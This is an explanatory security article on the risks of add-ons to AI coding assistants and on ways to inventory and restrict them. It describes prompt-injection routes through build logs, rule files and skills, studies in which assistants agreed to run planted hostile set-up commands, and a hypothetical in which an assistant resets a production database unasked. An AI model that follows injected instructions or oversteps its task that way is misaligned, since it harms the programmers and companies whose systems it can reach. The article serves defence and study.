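# Add-ons to AI coding assistants: security risks and how to limit their access to internal systems

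## Coding assistants, their add-ons and the access they inherit

An AI coding assistant is an AI system that reads and writes code and can run commands or call other software for a programmer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are well-known examples. Programmers use them in a terminal, in a code editor such as VS Code or on a remote machine. An add-on is anything a person installs to extend the assistant, its editor or the browser it uses. It might let the assistant search a company's logs, read a mailbox or start a deployment.

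A coding assistant usually works with the access of the person who started it. For a programmer, that often includes source code, cloud accounts and internal dashboards, and sometimes the production systems that customers depend on. Most security questions about add-ons concern how much of this access the assistant needs for its task and what prevents it from using the rest.

### How a coding assistant works

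Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to "find out why last night's build failed". The build ran on a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, the automated system that tests code changes and releases them to production. The build log is thousands of lines long.

The language model inside the assistant cannot open that log, because it only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the two take turns in OpenAI's assistant:

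1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may ask for, a note on the working directory and the programmer's request.
2. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it asks for the log of the last failed run.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and replies again, and so on until it stops asking for tools.

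In the build example, the log might show a database test timing out. The model calls tools to read the test's source file, then to list recent changes to it, then to run the test on the programmer's own machine, where it passes. It next retrieves last night's alerts from the programmer's mailbox, which include a notice of database maintenance at 2 a.m., and writes its answer. Including the call that fetched the log, that took five tool calls across a build service, a code repository, a laptop and a mailbox. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, according to Bolin.

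The model never acts directly, so the natural place for a check is before the harness carries out its request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes several settings for this check. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the programmer for approval before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky. Recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, so a programmer who keeps the default will not see most requests before they run.

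Tool results are kept after the call that returned them. Each new prompt in Codex begins with the whole of the previous one, so a line from a log returned by the first call is still in the prompt at the fifth. Claude Code also writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the programmer's machine. Such a stored record of a session, called an agent trace, helps auditors but also contains a second copy of anything sensitive the assistant read.

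### Where each kind of add-on runs

Add-ons differ in where their code runs and whose permissions it has there.

| Add-on | What it is | Where its code runs | Whose permissions it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Software in a web browser that can read or change pages | In the browser | Those the user granted it, which can include the user's signed-in sessions |
| Editor extension | Software in a code editor such as VS Code, Cursor or a JetBrains product | In a process beside the editor, usually on the programmer's machine | The editor's, which are normally the programmer's |
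| Plugin | A package for a coding assistant that can bundle skills, hooks, commands and connector settings | Hooks and scripts run wherever the assistant runs; the text of a skill goes into the prompt | The assistant's, which are normally the programmer's |
| Connector | A program or service that gives the assistant access to an outside system, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | On the programmer's machine or on a remote server | The programmer's if local; if remote, those of the credential it receives |

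Browser extensions are the easiest add-ons to underestimate. Anthropic's extension for Chrome shares the browser's login state, so Claude Code can work in Gmail, Google Docs or Notion without a connector or a password. The programmer in the build example may protect a mailbox with a hardware key, but after they sign in that morning, the assistant can use the mailbox too. Anthropic does not let a project's settings files turn on the browser connection, because downloading a repository should not be enough to connect the assistant to someone's browser.

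Editor extensions have no comparable site-by-site limits. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* states that the process running them has the same permissions as VS Code. An extension can read and write files, make network requests, start other programs and change workspace settings, so a spelling checker has the same permissions as a debugger. Microsoft's *Extension Host* lists configurations in which extensions run in the browser or in a remote container. Their access then depends on what that environment contains.

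A plugin's parts behave very differently. A skill is a file of written instructions, often with scripts, that the assistant loads to carry out a kind of task. A hook is a command that runs automatically when a session starts, when the programmer submits a prompt, or before and after each tool call. Anthropic's Claude Code runs hook commands with its own environment, the named settings that a program receives at launch, where many programmers keep access keys. Hooks can also be protective, because one that runs before a tool call can block it.

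People usually install and update plugins through a marketplace, which is a catalogue of add-ons. Anthropic's *Discover plugins* explains that installing a plugin brings in its skills, agents, hooks and connectors, along with any other plugins it depends on. Benjamin Kapner, writing for Red Hat in August 2026, objects that a skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts a connector, when the user agreed only to an install. His objection is a little too strong for Claude Code, whose install panel can list a plugin's parts in advance. But for plugins from a local or custom marketplace, the panel may state only that the parts will be discovered at installation, and a list of parts doesn't show what they do.

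Connectors can be local or remote. A local connector is a program that the assistant starts on the programmer's machine. A remote connector is a service on somebody else's server, whose operator can change its behaviour without changing any file the programmer can inspect. In January 2026, Codex had a sandbox, an operating-system boundary that limits which files and network addresses a program can use. Bolin wrote that the sandbox applied only to Codex's own shell tool, and that connector tools had to enforce their own limits.

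### What Agent Plugins 1.0 standardised

Until August 2026, plugin authors had to maintain a separate wrapper for each assistant they wanted to support. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a common format, published on 6 August with AWS, Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day.

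Under the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin is a directory with a `plugin.json` file at its top level. That file must give the specification version and the plugin's name; everything else in it is optional, including the plugin's own version number. The specification defines only two types of component: skills, which go in a `skills` folder, and connector settings, which go in `mcp.json`. The maintainers left out hooks and commands because these still differ too much between assistants. A plugin can still include them in a folder reserved for one assistant, which the others ignore. The same plugin can therefore add only instructions in one assistant but run commands at start-up in another.

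Some of the rules offer less protection than they seem to. An assistant must reject any packaged file whose real location is outside the plugin's directory, which stops a package from passing off someone else's file as its own. But according to the specification, these rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", so a local connector, once running, can open anything its user can open. Plugin authors must not put credentials in the connector settings, but the assistant's maker decides whether a connector inherits the programmer's environment, including any keys in it. The specification also leaves signing in to outside services to each assistant.

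Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), writing for Google in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, say the format also omits an install mechanism, a permission model, a sandboxing requirement and a check of where a package came from. They defend this by arguing that an editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform should provide different things to their users. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, likewise leaves permissions and trust to each client. This seems reasonable for a packaging format, but a security reviewer who knows that a plugin conforms to Agent Plugins 1.0 learns where to look for its skills and connectors and almost nothing about whether they are safe. The format is also not universal. Kirschner names VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Kiro as compatible clients, but not Claude Code.

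### Why most add-ons need no break-in

An add-on starts with access that an outside attacker would normally have to gain by stealing a password or exploiting a flaw. Claude Code can run any command the programmer could run, and the operating system generally runs the programmer's commands, the assistant and a plugin's script as the same user.

That user has usually signed in to many systems. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request, and a work laptop holds many of them, including cloud keys in configuration files, keys in the environment, session cookies in the browser and saved logins for code repositories. Ordinary features rely on these credentials. For example, Claude Code fetches plugins from a private marketplace using the git credentials already on the machine, without prompting for new ones. This is convenient, but a hostile program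 running under the same account could use the same saved logins.

Some access does not depend on the laptop. An OAuth grant, stored as a token, is a user's permission for one application to use their account in another. For example, a programmer creates one by clicking "allow" so that a connector can read their mail. Anyone who obtains the token can usually use the account from any machine, within the limits of the grant, until the token expires or someone revokes it. Such a grant played a part in the breach of the hosting company Vercel.

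Least privilege is an old rule in security engineering that each program should get only the access its task requires. Answering the build question required read access to one pipeline's logs, one repository and perhaps a folder of alerts. With a typical set of add-ons, the assistant could also send mail, push code and use every cloud key on the disk. No one decided to give it this extra access, which it inherited by running under the programmer's account.

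### Three ways things go wrong

The simplest case is an add-on that contains malicious code. Its author may have intended harm from the start, or an attacker may have taken over an honest author's account and published an update. The code runs the same way on the user's machine in either case, and the attack doesn't need the language model. A hook that runs when a session starts finishes before the programmer types anything, and Red Hat notes that plugin scripts run with "no model in the loop" to notice something odd. The breach of GitHub through an editor extension was an attack of this kind.

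An add-on that isn't malicious can also bring in hostile text. Anyone who proposes a change to an open-source project can write a commit message, which may end up in the build log. A connector working as intended will fetch that log, including the message. Prompt injection occurs when the assistant follows an instruction placed in material it reads, such as this message. The harness marks where material comes from, and Codex gives messages roles that indicate how much weight they should carry, but these marks are only advice to the model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that the programmer's request, the project's files and live data from outside all reach the model in one stream of tokens, with no structural boundary between instructions and everything else.

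In 2025 tests, Liu and colleagues planted 314 hostile instructions in rule files, which tell an assistant how to work on a project. They then gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot normal coding tasks and recorded the commands the assistants ran. The attacks' success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. These rates may not apply to today's versions, or to instructions planted in logs and mail. Rule files favour the attacker because assistants load them in order to follow them.

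People can disagree about who is at fault in such cases. Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, read rule files from the project directory and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel, without checking who had written them. Researchers at Pluto Security reported this as a vulnerability. According to Red Hat, Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, on the grounds that a user who agrees to trust a directory has agreed to trust the instructions in it. That position is coherent, but it infers a lot of consent from one click on a dialog.

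An attacker's skill file can contain both hostile code and hostile text. In a survey by the security company Snyk that Liu and colleagues cite, 91% of confirmed malicious skills combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

Finally, the assistant may overstep even without an attacker. If a programmer asks why a build failed, it might reset the database to test a reasonable theory that the database was stale. The programmer wanted only an explanation, but nothing in the loop limits the assistant to read-only actions when it is asked a question. A warning typed at the start, such as "leave production alone", offers limited protection, because the harness summarises long sessions to save space and Anthropic cautions that detailed early instructions may be lost. Claude Code can undo its own file edits, but not its changes to databases, outside services or deployments.

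These cases call for different defences. An allowlist, which blocks everything not explicitly permitted, can keep out a hostile extension. So can pinning, which fixes an add-on to one reviewed version, identified by a hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). Neither stops an instruction planted in a commit message from arriving through an approved connector, or an assistant from resetting a database without being asked. Limiting access helps in every case. If the only credential available to the assistant and its add-ons can read build logs and do nothing else, the database is safe from malicious hooks, planted instructions and the assistant's own unrequested actions, though the contents of the logs may still leak.

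## Listing add-ons and tracing what each can reach

A company can't limit an add-on's access until it knows the add-on exists. Approval records are unreliable for this because, as Anthropic tells administrators, anyone running Claude Code can connect any MCP server by default. An inventory therefore has to start from the machines and accounts themselves. Working out what each add-on could reach, including systems it has no direct connection to, is harder than listing the add-ons.

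### Where add-ons leave records

No single file lists every add-on. Anthropic documents the locations Claude Code uses, and Runlayer, which sells a scanner for AI tools, documents the ones used by many other assistants, editors and browsers.

| Kind of record | Main locations | What a search there misses |
|---|---|---|
| Editor extensions | Each user's extension folders for VS Code, Cursor and similar editors; the JetBrains data directory | Extensions on a remote machine or in a container where the programmer also works |
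| Browser extensions | `Preferences` and `Secure Preferences` in each Chrome, Edge or Brave profile; `extensions.json` in Firefox | Browsers on personal computers |
| Plugins | Claude Code's settings files, which list enabled plugins; `~/.claude/plugins/`, which holds their files | Plugins that only a cloud session loads |
| Hooks | Claude Code's settings files; each plugin's `hooks/hooks.json` | What the hook does, if it only calls a script stored elsewhere |
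| Connector settings | `~/.claude.json`; `.mcp.json` in a project's top folder; the files of each plugin | Connectors attached to a claude.ai account |
| OAuth grants | The service that issued them; the assistant keeps its own copy of the token | Grants at any service the company does not administer |

Project settings are easy to overlook because they come with a repository without being installed separately. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a connector from a project's `.mcp.json` file. When a script runs Claude Code without a terminal, Claude Code has nowhere to show that prompt and loads the connector without approval.

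Add-ons can also contain other add-ons. When a user enables a Claude Code plugin, the plugin's connectors start automatically. Claude Code's command for inspecting a connector hides the launch command of a plugin's local connector, which may contain credentials, so a reviewer has to open the plugin's files to see it. StepSecurity's *MCP Servers* describes a commercial scanner that identifies the plugin that supplied each connector, so an investigator who finds an odd connector can find every machine with the same plugin. The scanner also ignores the template settings that marketplaces include for plugins nobody has installed, while a simpler search would count those settings as connectors.

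The largest gap in a search of files is connectors tied to user accounts. If a programmer signs in to Claude Code with a claude.ai account, that account's connectors become available automatically. On company plans only administrators can add connectors, but a programmer who signs in with a personal account gets whatever connectors they added to it. Some connectors that Anthropic hosts, including Gmail and Microsoft 365, accept sign-ins only through claude.ai, so the laptop's connector settings may not list them.

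OAuth grants need to be checked separately with each service that issued them. An administrator of a mail or source-hosting service can usually list the applications that employees have authorised. Checking only the laptop can miss grants that are still in force. For example, removing a remote connector from Claude Code deletes the stored token but does not revoke it at the issuer, unless the user runs a logout command first.

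### Collecting the records from many machines

A large company can list add-ons with osquery, an open-source program that presents a computer's state as database tables. The program's table of Chrome extensions includes the permissions each one requires, according to the security vendor Uptycs. Swif, a device-management company, publishes a query that lists VS Code extensions for every user account on macOS, Windows and Linux.

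Elastic's *Osquery Manager integration* adds ready-made sets of queries for AI tools. They collect names, versions, paths and ports but do not read file contents, so they can show that a laptop has a connector settings file without showing which connectors are in it. Elastic's queries for extensions and settings files return the full list at every run, whereas its queries for running programs return only what has changed. A connector that has run continuously for a month appears once, on the day it started, so an auditor who looks at the past week could easily conclude that nobody uses it.

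Commercial scanners parse the settings files. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* describes a job that a company's device-management system runs on each laptop at set times. The job records the email address of the assistant's subscription, which distinguishes company accounts from personal ones. It can also rebuild earlier connector calls from agent traces, so it may find a connector that someone used and then removed. Golf, another vendor, scans editor settings every 15 minutes.

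A small company may not need any of this. Pixee's *Your AI Coding Assistant Has CI/CD Privileges and None of the Controls* (2026) describes a 30-minute audit of three machines, used by a senior programmer, a junior programmer and a contractor. The audit may well show whether the approved list resembles what people run, though three machines are too few to show how common an add-on is.

Duplicate rows in the raw results need to be merged before anyone counts them. SafeDep's scanner reports each sign of use, so one tool with settings in three places produces three rows. Connector names are little help in matching rows because users choose them, and Anthropic warns that a user can call any server `github`. It is safer to match remote connectors by address and local ones by their full launch command.

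### How an inventory fails

An inventory can show no add-ons on a computer that has them. Nightfall's *MCP Server Visibility* warns that its list of connectors stays empty for any Mac whose management profile is older than version 3, even if the scanning software is current. The software can update itself, but IT staff have to deploy the profile, so the profile can easily be outdated when the software is current. An administrator would then see no connectors on that Mac, whether or not the programmer had any.

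Runlayer's scanner can also miss a repository on a second drive or deep in a crowded folder, because it searches for projects only inside the user's home folder, by default to a depth of seven levels and for at most 60 seconds. Its optional check of running programs cannot detect a connector that starts and exits between scans.

Filtering for "AI" can also hide risky add-ons, because an add-on does not have to involve AI to reach what the assistant reaches. The extension behind the GitHub breach, for example, was Nx Console, a tool for a build system (Voss, 2026, *Your Editor Extensions Run as You*). Runlayer's review page shows only the marketplace and browser extensions it recognises as AI-related, even though the scanner may store others.

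Some of these failures show up when an administrator compares one record with another:

- **Machines that reported against machines the company owns.** A programmer's laptop with no editor extensions at all is more likely a failed scan than an austere programmer.
- **Running connectors against settings files.** Runlayer marks a program as "runtime only" if it is running but matches no settings the scanner found. Someone should find out where those settings are.
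- **OAuth grants against connectors.** A grant with no matching connector may be a leftover token, a personal device or a connector attached to an account.

It also helps to test the inventory by installing a harmless add-on of each kind on a test machine, with one connector in a project folder and another inside a plugin, and seeing which ones show up.

Elastic's queries can also produce false alarms. On macOS and Linux, they report credential files that an AI program has open. On Windows, they can only pair AI programs with credential files that belong to the same user, so a match there is not evidence that the program opened the file or stole credentials.

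### How many add-ons employers do not know about

The available figures come from companies that sell security products, and none of them quite answers this question.

Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) draws on anonymised telemetry from nearly 10,000 developer environments. Snyk found live connectors in 50.8% of them, with 4,524 unique configurations overall. Developers had an average of 18 skills each, and one machine had 135. These counts cover everything developers had installed, presumably including some add-ons their employers had approved.

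The security company Reco tried to measure approval and found that 80% of the AI tools employees used, including browser extensions and connectors, were ungoverned, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*. By contrast, companies had authorised 79% of their online software overall. Reco also counted about 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size companies. Both AI figures cover all employees, and those for programmers alone may be higher or lower. SecurityBrief UK describes Reco's telemetry as coming from large enterprises, so it is unclear where the figure for smaller companies came from.

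Two other vendor figures are less directly relevant. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), a report for Akamai, says that nearly half of workplace AI conversations take place on personal accounts. In a Cycode survey of more than 400 security leaders and practitioners, 81% said they lacked visibility into AI use (Digital IT News, *AI-Generated Code*). The survey result reflects how security staff see their own knowledge and doesn't measure how many add-ons they have missed.

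Vendors disagree on which connectors count as unknown, or "shadow". Runlayer uses the term for any connector configured outside its own product, while Nightfall uses it only for connectors with no tie to a recognised assistant. If a programmer adds a connector to Cursor without telling the company, Runlayer will count it and Nightfall usually will not. A company would get a better count of its own unknown connectors by scanning its machines than by relying on one of these percentages.

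### One programmer's add-ons

For each add-on on the list, the reviewer should record whose identity it uses, what it can read, what it can change or send, who can update it and where its data goes. The reviewer then writes down the access the add-on needs for its work. The company may be able to remove any access beyond that.

Suppose a programmer maintains a company's billing service, whose code is in two repositories. They use Claude Code with four connections: a signed-in browser, mail, a read-only error-log service, and a source host with a token for 40 repositories. They also have an editor extension that formats code and a plugin whose start-up hook loads the team's coding rules.

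| Add-on | Identity it uses | Can read | Can change or send | Who can update it | Where its data goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, through an extension | The programmer's, on every site where they are signed in | Any page they can open | Forms, settings and messages on those sites | The extension's publisher | The model's provider; any site the browser visits |
| Mail connector | The programmer's, through an OAuth grant | The whole mailbox | Mail in the programmer's name | The connector's operator | The operator; the model's provider; any recipient |
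| Error-log connector | The programmer's, through a read-only grant | Errors from every production service | Nothing in the log service | The connector's operator | The operator; the model's provider |
| Source-host connector | The programmer's, through a token | Code in 40 repositories | Code in the same 40 | The connector's operator | The operator; the model's provider; readers of those repositories |
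| Editor extension | The programmer's account on the laptop | Any file or saved key that account can open | Files, programs and network requests | The extension's publisher | Any address the laptop can reach |
| Plugin with start-up hook | The programmer's account on the laptop | The same files, plus the assistant's environment | Files, programs and network requests | The plugin's author; the marketplace's owner | Any address the laptop can reach; the model's provider |

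The updates column needs more care than it usually gets. If a remote connector's operator changes its tools during a session, Claude Code fetches the new list. A reviewer who approved a connector to search mail may find a week later that it can also delete mail.

Billing work needs far less access than the table lists. The programmer has to read billing errors, change two repositories, look at one dashboard and see a folder of alerts. They do not need the assistant to send mail. The token covers 38 more repositories than the work requires. The formatter needs only the files in the current project but can reach nearly the entire laptop. The hook needs one file of coding rules.

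This kind of excess is common in published connectors. According to SC Media, Reco examined 500 of them and found that 50% let an assistant run shell commands, 82% let it read and write local files, and 40% combined both with outbound network access, a combination few jobs seem to need. Reco picked the connectors by keyword from a public catalogue, so the figures describe what is available rather than what programmers install.

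Pixee suggests comparing the assistant with the machine that runs the company's builds, and treating anything the assistant can do beyond that as a finding. This quick benchmark works well for file access and logging but badly for credentials, because a build machine may hold the keys to production, and an assistant with less access than that can still have far too much.

### Indirect routes

Each row in the table shows only what an add-on can reach directly. To find the rest, the reviewer asks two questions about each row. Could anything the add-on reads contain a credential, or a means of getting one? Does any other system act automatically on what the add-on writes or sends? The reviewer adds any system found this way to the list and asks the same questions about it, stopping when no new systems turn up.

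**Mail access can open other accounts.** Many services will reset a password for anyone who can open a link sent to the account's email address. The mail connector can read these links, so it can reach every account that uses this mailbox for recovery, even if the service isn't in the table. Requiring a second proof of identity that doesn't arrive by mail would close this route. Limiting the connector to the alerts folder would also close it, provided reset messages never land there.

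**A log connector can read anything a program writes to its logs.** Suppose the billing service fails to reach a payment provider and writes the whole failed request, including the access token, into its error message. The connector's read-only access to the log service does not limit what someone could do with that token, which may allow refunds. The billing service should have removed the token before writing the log.

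**Browser access bypasses the token's limit.** The source-host token is limited to 40 repositories, but the programmer is also signed in to the source host in the browser. Through the browser, the assistant can open every repository the programmer can. Narrowing the token to two repositories would achieve little while the assistant still has this access.

**Local code can reach every saved credential.** If the programmer set up the source-host connector with a token in its settings, the formatter and the start-up hook can both read that token from the disk, though neither needs access to the source host. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in public connector settings files in 2025, so the practice is widespread. Voss describes a similar attack at GitHub, in which a poisoned editor extension collected credentials from an employee's laptop and the attacker used them to copy about 3,800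 internal repositories. The employee had legitimate access to all of them, but nothing checked whether an extension for a build tool should be able to use that access.

If a pipeline builds and releases every change to a repository without requiring approval before release, an add-on with permission to change the code can also change the running service.

Some attacks need two add-ons. For example, an outsider can trigger an error that puts instructions in the logs. When the assistant reads them through the log connector, it may follow them and send data out through the mail connector. Neither connector looks dangerous on its own, so the reviewer also has to consider pairs.

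The reviewer cannot settle all of these questions in the table. Each account's recovery address can be looked up in its settings, but whether the logs contain tokens depends on what every program prints when it fails. Searching last month's logs for strings that look like credentials gives a partial answer, which the next release may change. The reviewer should enter that result with its date and mark the route as open until the programs themselves strip credentials from their errors.

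## Deciding which add-ons to allow

Some add-ons are malicious from their first release. Reviewers have to catch these without an earlier, harmless version to compare them with, and they can't rely on user complaints, because a malicious add-on may still do everything its listing promises.

### Hostile add-ons that worked as advertised

In January 2026, the security company Koi reported that two AI assistants in the official VS Code marketplace were copying their users' code. Koi's *MaliciousCorgi* puts their combined installs at 1.5 million, 1.35 million of them for one extension with "ChatGPT" in its name. Both extensions answered coding questions and completed code by sending about 20 lines around the cursor to a server. They also sent the full contents of every file the programmer opened and every later edit. The operator could collect up to 50 more files from the project at any time,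 without the programmer doing anything.

Koi treats 1.5 million installs as 1.5 million developers, but the number of developers is probably lower because one person can install an extension on several machines. Koi found the 50-file command in the code but does not report how often the operator used it.

The thefts on JetBrains Marketplace were narrower. *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* (Makari, 2026) identified at least 15 hostile editor extensions (JetBrains calls them plugins) from seven publisher accounts. They offered chat, code review and unit tests using DeepSeek and other models, which required the user's own API key. When the user saved the key, the extension sent a copy to the attacker. The first extension appeared at the end of October 2025, more than seven months before JetBrains removed them all in June 2026.

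Makari counts close to 70,000 installs but warns that publishers can inflate download figures. There is good reason for the warning, because two of the 15 listed extensions account for about 53,000 of the downloads and were released on 9 and 10 June, about a week before JetBrains received the reports on 16 June. The other 13 had about 16,700 downloads between them. The listings also carried fake five-star reviews.

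JetBrains (2026) explained that its automated verifier checked compatibility and the use of programming interfaces. It did not trace where an extension sent an API key after the user entered it. JetBrains is now adding rules that flag unencrypted connections, raw IP addresses and weakened certificate checks, and that send extensions handling API keys to code review. Most of these rules closely match this campaign. The code review seems most likely to catch a different attack.

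JetBrains also disabled the extensions remotely, which took effect when each user next restarted the editor. Users still had to revoke their keys, because the attacker already had copies.

Both cases are hard for a reviewer to judge because an AI assistant has good reasons to read code, hold a key and contact a server. The same behaviour would look suspicious in a spelling checker. A company needs only a few AI assistants, so it can reasonably allow only those from makers it has a contract with.

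JetBrains recommends assistants that connect through the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for messages between an editor and an assistant. These assistants run as separate programs, and the protocol does not limit what they can open on the laptop, so they need the same review as other add-ons.

### How common malicious skills are

Skills are even easier to publish than editor extensions. According to Liu and colleagues, publishing a skill requires only a markdown file and a week-old GitHub account.

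Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) scanned 3,984 skills for Snyk in February. They covered every skill on ClawHub, the public catalogue for an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw, and the 100 most used skills on another catalogue, skills.sh. Their scanner combined fixed rules with language models that evaluated each skill. It raised at least one critical flag on 534 skills (13.4%). The researchers then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9% of all the skills scanned.

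The study's often-quoted 13.4% figure is based on a program's warnings. The count of 76 is a minimum, because the researchers did not have time to check every flagged skill. It also includes copies of the same skill republished under other names, and one party had produced more than 40 skills from a single pattern. Eight of the 76 were still available when Snyk published.

The study is weaker evidence about how well the scanner works. Snyk's critical detectors each caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but the researchers had found those skills by checking what the detectors flagged, so the test could not include a malicious skill that every detector missed. None of the 100 popular skills got a critical flag, which is encouraging, although Snyk also saw malicious skills with large download counts.

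If a malicious skill gets through, the assistant may not refuse it. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) took 471 commands from a public library of attack tests and had six language models write a harmless-sounding description for each. The resulting 2,826 skill files each presented a command as a required set-up step. The researchers put the files in test projects and asked two coding assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app, with every action approved automatically.

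Gemini CLI went along with the hostile step in about 96% of completed runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. The assistants explicitly recognised a threat in only 2% of all runs. When they didn't go along, they usually overlooked the step or moved on without committing to it.

Here, an assistant "went along" if it said it would run the command, and the study counted that as a success for the attacker. The researchers confirmed that the command ran in one of 5,629 runs. Their explanation, which seems plausible, is that their set-up stopped each run after 120 seconds and used a sandbox that mostly prevented writing. The study therefore measured willingness and cannot give a rate of damage.

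Other parts of the design favoured the attacker. The request included instructions to look at the available skills and carry out necessary steps without asking. The labels for Qwen Code are also unreliable, since the three models that judged the transcripts agreed no more often than expected by chance. The rate would be 22% using one model's labels alone and 95% using another's. A human check of the disputed runs supported a figure near 71%, though only one person did the labelling.

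Yang and colleagues did not test Claude Code, Codex, Copilot or Cursor, and they used only one task and one style of disguise. Their results still give a company good reason not to rely on the assistant to filter out bad skills.

### How far to trust a scanner

By October 2026, skills.sh listed over 1.3 million skills, far more than people can read, so scanners do most of the checking. Different scanners disagree a surprising amount about the same skills.

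*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus engines, a static analyser looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what a skill's instructions would let an assistant do. Together, they flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 82% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 were flagged by all three. *Context Matters* (2026) found similarly little agreement among five scanners. Of the 27,111 skills it tested, only 33 were flagged by all five.

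Some of this disagreement could come from scanners using different names for the same problem. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by translating the scanners' categories into a common list of attack mechanisms. For 386 skills with reports from four scanners, 80% of the reported combinations of skill and mechanism still appeared in only one scanner's report. For 317 skills known to be malicious, tested with a different set of three scanners, the figure was 82%.

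One example is a voice-message skill that passes an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner rated this as high severity and blocked the skill. SkillSpector passed the skill with a medium-severity warning about something else, and two other scanners passed it without a warning about the token.

These comparisons don't show which scanner was right. For *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people with security experience labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. They marked any skill that deserved a human look, which is a broader category than malware. The best of the three scanners flagged 61% of those skills, and the worst flagged 22%. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so the rates may not hold for newer skills.

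How well detection tools work also depends on the type of attack. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept only those whose bad behaviour appeared in a sandbox. The strongest detector made for skills caught 98.4% of the skills with hostile code but did far worse on those with hostile instructions.

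Guo and colleagues also found that how well a tool scores depends heavily on the test. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full set but at the top on malicious skills collected from public catalogues. Two accounts were the source of 81% of those skills. A vendor's detection rate on "real-world malware" may therefore reflect success against only one or two prolific attackers.

Blocking everything that any scanner flags is also a bad policy. SkillSpector alone flagged 49% of the skills on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, describe its flags as advice about risk rather than accusations. In Guo and colleagues' tests, one tool borrowed from another field wrongly flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

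A company can still use scanners to reject add-ons and to decide what a person should read first. The later web version of the Snyk study, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), recommends that marketplaces hold any skill with a critical finding until someone has reviewed it. The same rule would suit a company, preferably with one scanner for code and another for instructions. A clean result from both is weak evidence that a skill is safe, especially if the skill is mostly text.

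### Four installation policies

**Open installation** lets programmers install any add-on from a public marketplace. The company then depends on the marketplace's checks and on each programmer's judgement, and both failed in the VS Code and JetBrains cases. This policy makes sense only on machines that hold nothing sensitive.

**A blocklist** stops add-ons that someone has already identified as bad. It is the quickest way to remove an add-on from every machine on the day a report comes out, but it would not have stopped the JetBrains extensions during the seven months before anyone reported them. Those extensions were 15 renamed versions of similar code, so a blocklist based on names would need a new entry for each version.

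An allowlist would have blocked all 17 of these extensions, except any that a reviewer had approved. The main drawback is the work of reviewing add-ons. Some companies reduce this work by approving whole publishers, which is reasonable for a large firm they already depend on but risky for an individual author. An allowlist does not stop a bad update to an approved add-on. Preventing that requires pinning the add-on to the approved version.

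**A private marketplace** is a company-run catalogue containing only add-ons the company has reviewed. It gives programmers one place to look and lets the company decide when new versions become available. But someone has to keep the copies current, or programmers will be left with old versions that have known flaws.

Most companies with access worth protecting should probably use an allowlist for editor extensions and connectors, a private marketplace for plugins and skills, and a blocklist for emergencies. A very small company could manage with a short allowlist and no private marketplace.

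### Settings in five products

By early 2026, each of these products let administrators restrict at least some add-ons. The products' makers often add and rename settings, so an administrator should test each restriction by trying to install an add-on it is meant to block.

| Product | Main settings | Add-ons they restrict | Add-ons they leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | `extensions.allowed`, enforced through the `AllowedExtensions` policy; `chat.mcp.access` | Editor extensions; connectors that VS Code itself loads | Skills in project folders; connectors that a separate assistant loads |
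| Claude Code | `strictKnownMarketplaces`; `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`; `allowManagedHooksOnly` | Sources of plugins; connectors; hooks | Skills copied in by hand; editor extensions |
| Codex | The `mcp_servers` list in `requirements.toml` | Connectors | Skills; editor extensions |
| GitHub Copilot | The organisation's MCP policy, with a registry address and a "Registry only" option | Connectors | Skills; editor extensions |
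| Cursor | `AllowedExtensions`; the connector allowlist in the team dashboard | Editor extensions; connectors | Skills and rule files in projects |

An administrator can give VS Code a list of allowed publishers, extensions or particular versions of an extension. VS Code then blocks everything not on the list and disables any unlisted extension already installed. The administrator should set the list through the company's device-management system, since a programmer can edit an ordinary settings file. Microsoft also offers a private marketplace that companies can host themselves.

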